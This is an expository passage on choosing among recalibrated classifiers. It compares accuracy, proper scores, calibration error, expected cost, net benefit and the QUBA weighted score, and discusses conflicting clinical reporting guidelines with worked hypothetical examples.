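A network's confidence on examples it has memorised is usually higher than its accuracy on new cases, so the team needs fresh data to fit a temperature. The team also needs fresh data to evaluate the model it chooses. If 20 models are all truly 85% accurate and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 87% on 1,000 cases by luck. Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the best model's score will still tend to be too high. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, says that evaluation data should be separate from the data for training, tuning and model selection, with no participants in common.

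Recalibration comes before the comparison because it can change whether one model beats another on both accuracy and calibration. Guo and colleagues' ResNet, for example, beat their LeNet on both only after temperature scaling.

Accuracy can be a bad guide to whether recalibration has improved a model. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women and found 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibrating it improved every strictly proper score, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly. Recalibration raised the estimated risks, which moved more women above the threshold. The model therefore caught more malignant tumours but also gave more false alarms. Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that a missed malignancy is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

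### What to measure

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong labels matter even to users who ignore confidence |
| Brier score or log loss | It covers calibration and separation together |
| ECE with an interval | The interval shows whether a difference between candidates could be chance |
| Largest gap by class or group | A good average can hide a hospital where the model is overconfident |
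| Errors and reviews at the intended threshold | They are closest to what users will experience |
| The same measures on shifted data | Calibration on familiar and shifted data can move in opposite directions |

A model's results at the threshold for human review can matter far more than its other results. When Das and colleagues recalibrated their classifier of virus contents, accuracy barely changed. The least reliable 34.5% of cases then contained 72.5% of the errors, and passing those cases to a person cut the error rate among automated decisions from 16.8% to 6.9%.

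Results for each class are necessary because a single number for many classes can hide poor performance on one of them, as *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) warns. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a trade report on a 2026 review, concludes that for groups of people, no single metric is enough and both subgroup performance and calibration have a role.

Future data isn't available for testing, so Roschewitz and colleagues chose the strength of label smoothing using only unshifted data. A team can similarly keep one hospital or camera out of training, calibration and tuning, then test on it as a stand-in for the shift it expects. All candidates should be tested on the same cases, since a model can look better merely because its published results come from easier patients.

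### Three candidates and three winners

In a hypothetical example, a team recalibrates models D, E and F, then compares them on 1,000 cases. Each model assigns every case one of two confidence levels. The team assigns a loss of 1 to each review and 20 to each error, so it acts without review when confidence is above 0.95.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident group | 800 at 0.96, 94% right | 500 at 0.99, 99% right | 400 at 0.98, 98% right |
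| Less confident group | 200 at 0.80, 80% right | 500 at 0.76, 76% right | 600 at 0.83, 83% right |
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| ECE | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gap at any hospital | 9 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| Errors acted on | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Reviews | 200 | 500 | 600 |
| Total cost | 1,160 | 600 | 760 |

Model E has the lowest expected cost, and model D has the lowest Brier score. If the team rejects every model with a gap above 5 points at any hospital and then picks the most accurate of the rest, it chooses F.

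None of the three models is dominated. But if the table had ended with the hospital gap, F would have dominated E, with higher accuracy, a better Brier score, a smaller gap and the same ECE, and the team would have discarded E, its cheapest model. Dominated models are safe to discard only if the criteria include the cost of the intended use.

### Choosing by expected cost

Expected cost is a good criterion for a team that knows how people will use the model and can estimate, even very roughly, what mistakes cost. In the example, D is cheapest if an error costs less than about 7 reviews, and E is cheapest if an error costs between about 7 and 100 reviews. Above 100, the team would review every case whichever model it chose.

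Doing without a model should always be one of the options. Reviewing all 1,000 cases costs 1,000, so D, the most accurate candidate, is worse than no model at all for this team. Van Calster and colleagues make the same kind of check with net benefit. For a threshold $t$, with $TP$ true positives and $FP$ false positives among $n$ patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

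At the 10% threshold, ADNEX found 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and flagged 164 benign ones, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that policy, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 malignant tumours. The 10% threshold counts each missed tumour as nine unnecessary operations, or 180 in total, so the net gain from using ADNEX is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations.

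A limit on reviews can change which model is best. If the team's staff can review only the 200 least confident cases, 48 errors remain with D, 76 with F and 77 with E. D is then the best model, even though the cost of an error hasn't changed.

### Choosing by a single proper score

A developer who releases a model to many users cannot know how much each kind of error would harm each of them, so a proper score is a reasonable summary. The choice of score still favours some users over others. Flores and colleagues note that, for yes/no problems, the Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold, while log loss weights a threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. In the example, log loss also ranks D first (0.285), but it puts E (0.304) ahead of F (0.313).

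If the team knows that the threshold lies between $a$ and $b$, it can average the cost over that range only. Flores and colleagues prove that for yes/no problems this average is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\text{clip}(s))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $s$ is the stated probability, $y$ is the outcome, and clip moves any value below $a$ up to $a$ and any value above $b$ down to $b$. The second term is what a perfect forecast would score after the same clipping. Errors in the probability now count only if they could change a decision within the range. A stated 40% and a stated 90% are equally good if every plausible threshold is below 5%.

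Flores and colleagues tried this on models of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women at high risk, but proposed risk thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers adapted one boosted-tree model to a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst of the four models (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but its average loss over the relevant range of thresholds was 18% lower than theirs. A team that compared only ordinary Brier scores would have rejected the most useful model for this treatment decision.

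### Hard limits followed by accuracy

Hard limits are appropriate when a better average cannot make up for a failure, such as when a regulator or a contract requires trustworthy probabilities at every hospital. In the example, though, E also meets the limit and costs 160 less than F. The team would have done better to apply the limit and then compare costs instead of accuracy.

Setting a limit on the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy also requires enough data, because gaps measured in small groups are noisy. At a hospital with 50 test cases, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would exceed a 5-point limit by chance nearly one time in four.

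Van Calster and colleagues object to one popular kind of limit, a minimum sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. The probability threshold needed to meet it varies with the model and the patients, so doctors could have to accept far more unnecessary operations per cancer found than they think justified. This objection applies to limits that replace a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, but not to a limit on miscalibration at each hospital.

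### Weighted sums and the QUBA score

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a number that reflects its importance, then adds the results. The team could score each model as its accuracy minus $w$ times its largest hospital gap. D scores highest if $w$ is below 0.37, and F scores highest if it is above. E never scores highest for any positive $w$, because F is better on both measures. Unlike the harm caused by an error, $w$ does not correspond to anything the team could look up or estimate.

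Hesse and colleagues propose a more elaborate sum, the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), for the nine qualities in their survey:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's result on quality $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation across the surveyed models, excluding the top and bottom tenth. Calibration error and number of parameters count negatively. A QUBA score of 1 means the model is on average one standard deviation better than a typical one.

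Standardising makes qualities measured on different scales comparable, which a plain average would not do. Hesse and colleagues also rejected averaging the models' ranks, because ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models and change whenever someone adds a model.

By default, accuracy, calibration, class balance and number of parameters have a weight of 1 each. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, and object focus (ignoring the background) and shape bias (relying on shape rather than texture) have 1/2 each. The weights add up to 6, so calibration counts for a sixth of the score, as much as having few parameters. The table shows the models in second and third place.

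| | Weight | Hiera-B-Plus | ConvNeXtV2-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Calibration error | 1 | 0.0130 | 0.0023 |
| Class balance | 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 69 | 88 |
| Robustness to attacks | 1/3 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Robustness to corruption | 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Robustness to new domains | 1/3 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Object focus | 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Shape bias | 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
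| **QUBA score** | | **1.03** | **0.96** |

ConvNeXtV2-B is better than Hiera-B-Plus on six of the nine qualities, including accuracy, and its calibration error is less than a fifth as large. It still ranks lower on the combined score, mainly because Hiera-B-Plus has much better class balance. A poorly calibrated model can therefore have a high combined score, just as it can have high accuracy.

Some miscalibration may even raise a model's class-balance score. Half of the score depends on how little the average confidence varies between classes. A very high temperature would push confidence towards 1/1,000 for every class, which would make this half almost perfect but ruin calibration. The vision-language models in the survey do have both unusually good class balance (0.90) and very high calibration error. It is uncertain whether this explains Hiera-B-Plus's score, because Hesse and colleagues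 do not say whether that model is overconfident or underconfident.

They answer such concerns by saying that users can adjust the weights. When they doubled the weight of calibration, the top five models stayed fairly stable, with small changes in order. With that weighting, ConvNeXtV2-B overtakes Hiera-B-Plus if their calibration errors differ by more than about 0.4 standard deviations, which they very likely do. But a big enough advantage elsewhere can still make up for poor calibration, so a larger weight does not set a minimum standard.

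Hesse and colleagues also re-estimated the means and standard deviations from random sets of 100 models, and the rankings were almost the same (an average rank correlation of 0.97). The ranking is therefore stable, but it may not match a particular user's needs. DINOv2-B-reg, for example, is as accurate as Hiera-B-Plus and far better calibrated, but ranks 25th.

A weighted sum like QUBA is most useful for shortlisting models from a large catalogue. The team can then recalibrate those models, which Hesse and colleagues did not do, and compare them by cost.

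### Published guidance and its conflicts

Recent clinical guidance mostly agrees that accuracy is not enough. Collins and colleagues define model evaluation as measuring discrimination (how well a model separates people with and without the outcome), calibration and clinical utility. For calibration, they prefer a smoothed plot to a single number. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy and other measures at a fixed threshold give no information about calibration.

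Van Calster and colleagues are more specific. They assessed 32 measures for yes/no outcomes and advise against 15 of them, including accuracy. They consider four things essential to report:

- AUROC, here the chance that a person with the disease gets a higher probability than one without it
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit, plotted over the range of reasonable thresholds
- the distribution of stated probabilities for people with and without the disease.

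The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025.

Sources disagree most sharply about the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, calls F1 particularly important when one class is rare. Van Calster and colleagues rate it the worst of their 32 measures, the only one that is both improper and unclear in what it measures. F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class counts as positive. The same ADNEX predictions at the 10% threshold have an F1 of 0.82 if "malignant" is the positive class and 0.76 if "benign" is.

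The guidelines also differ on when to check calibration. STORM-AI lists calibration for models that predict future outcomes but not for those that make a diagnosis. Maier-Hein and colleagues, a consortium of 73 experts on image analysis, recommend several complementary metrics but include one for calibration only if the user asks for it. To score the predicted labels, they recommend expected cost if some errors are worse than others, and otherwise accuracy or similar measures. Van Calster and Collins both belonged to that consortium, so the difference probably reflects its broader scope, which includes tasks such as outlining organs, where the probabilities may go unused. A diagnostic classifier needs a calibration check if its confidence is used to decide which patients see a doctor.

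Neural networks can be badly overconfident even when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. Van Calster and colleagues suggest that calibration may matter less in that case, which may be true of carefully fitted regression models but is risky advice for neural networks.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about proper scores. Flores and colleagues want them used much more, partly because there is no meaningful way to combine an AUROC and an ECE into one judgement. Van Calster and colleagues find separate measures of discrimination and calibration more informative for understanding a model, but they too consider proper scores useful for choosing between models. A team can follow both views by using separate measures to find out what is wrong with each candidate and an overall score or cost to choose between them.

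### How often researchers report calibration

Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to check which metrics appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a machine learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was the most common metric. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score, and fewer than 5% did at ICML. These figures are only indirect evidence about calibration, because a paper can report ECE or a calibration plot without using a proper score.

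Earlier medical research often reported little about model performance. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care*, a 2021 review, covered 90 studies, of which 31 gave no performance results and 46 gave only one measure. The reviewers' list of measures included sensitivity, F1 and AUROC but nothing on calibration. More recently, *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, a systematic review, recommended that future studies routinely report calibration.

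No comparable count seems to exist for model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a calibration plot, but one prominent example does not show how common the practice is.
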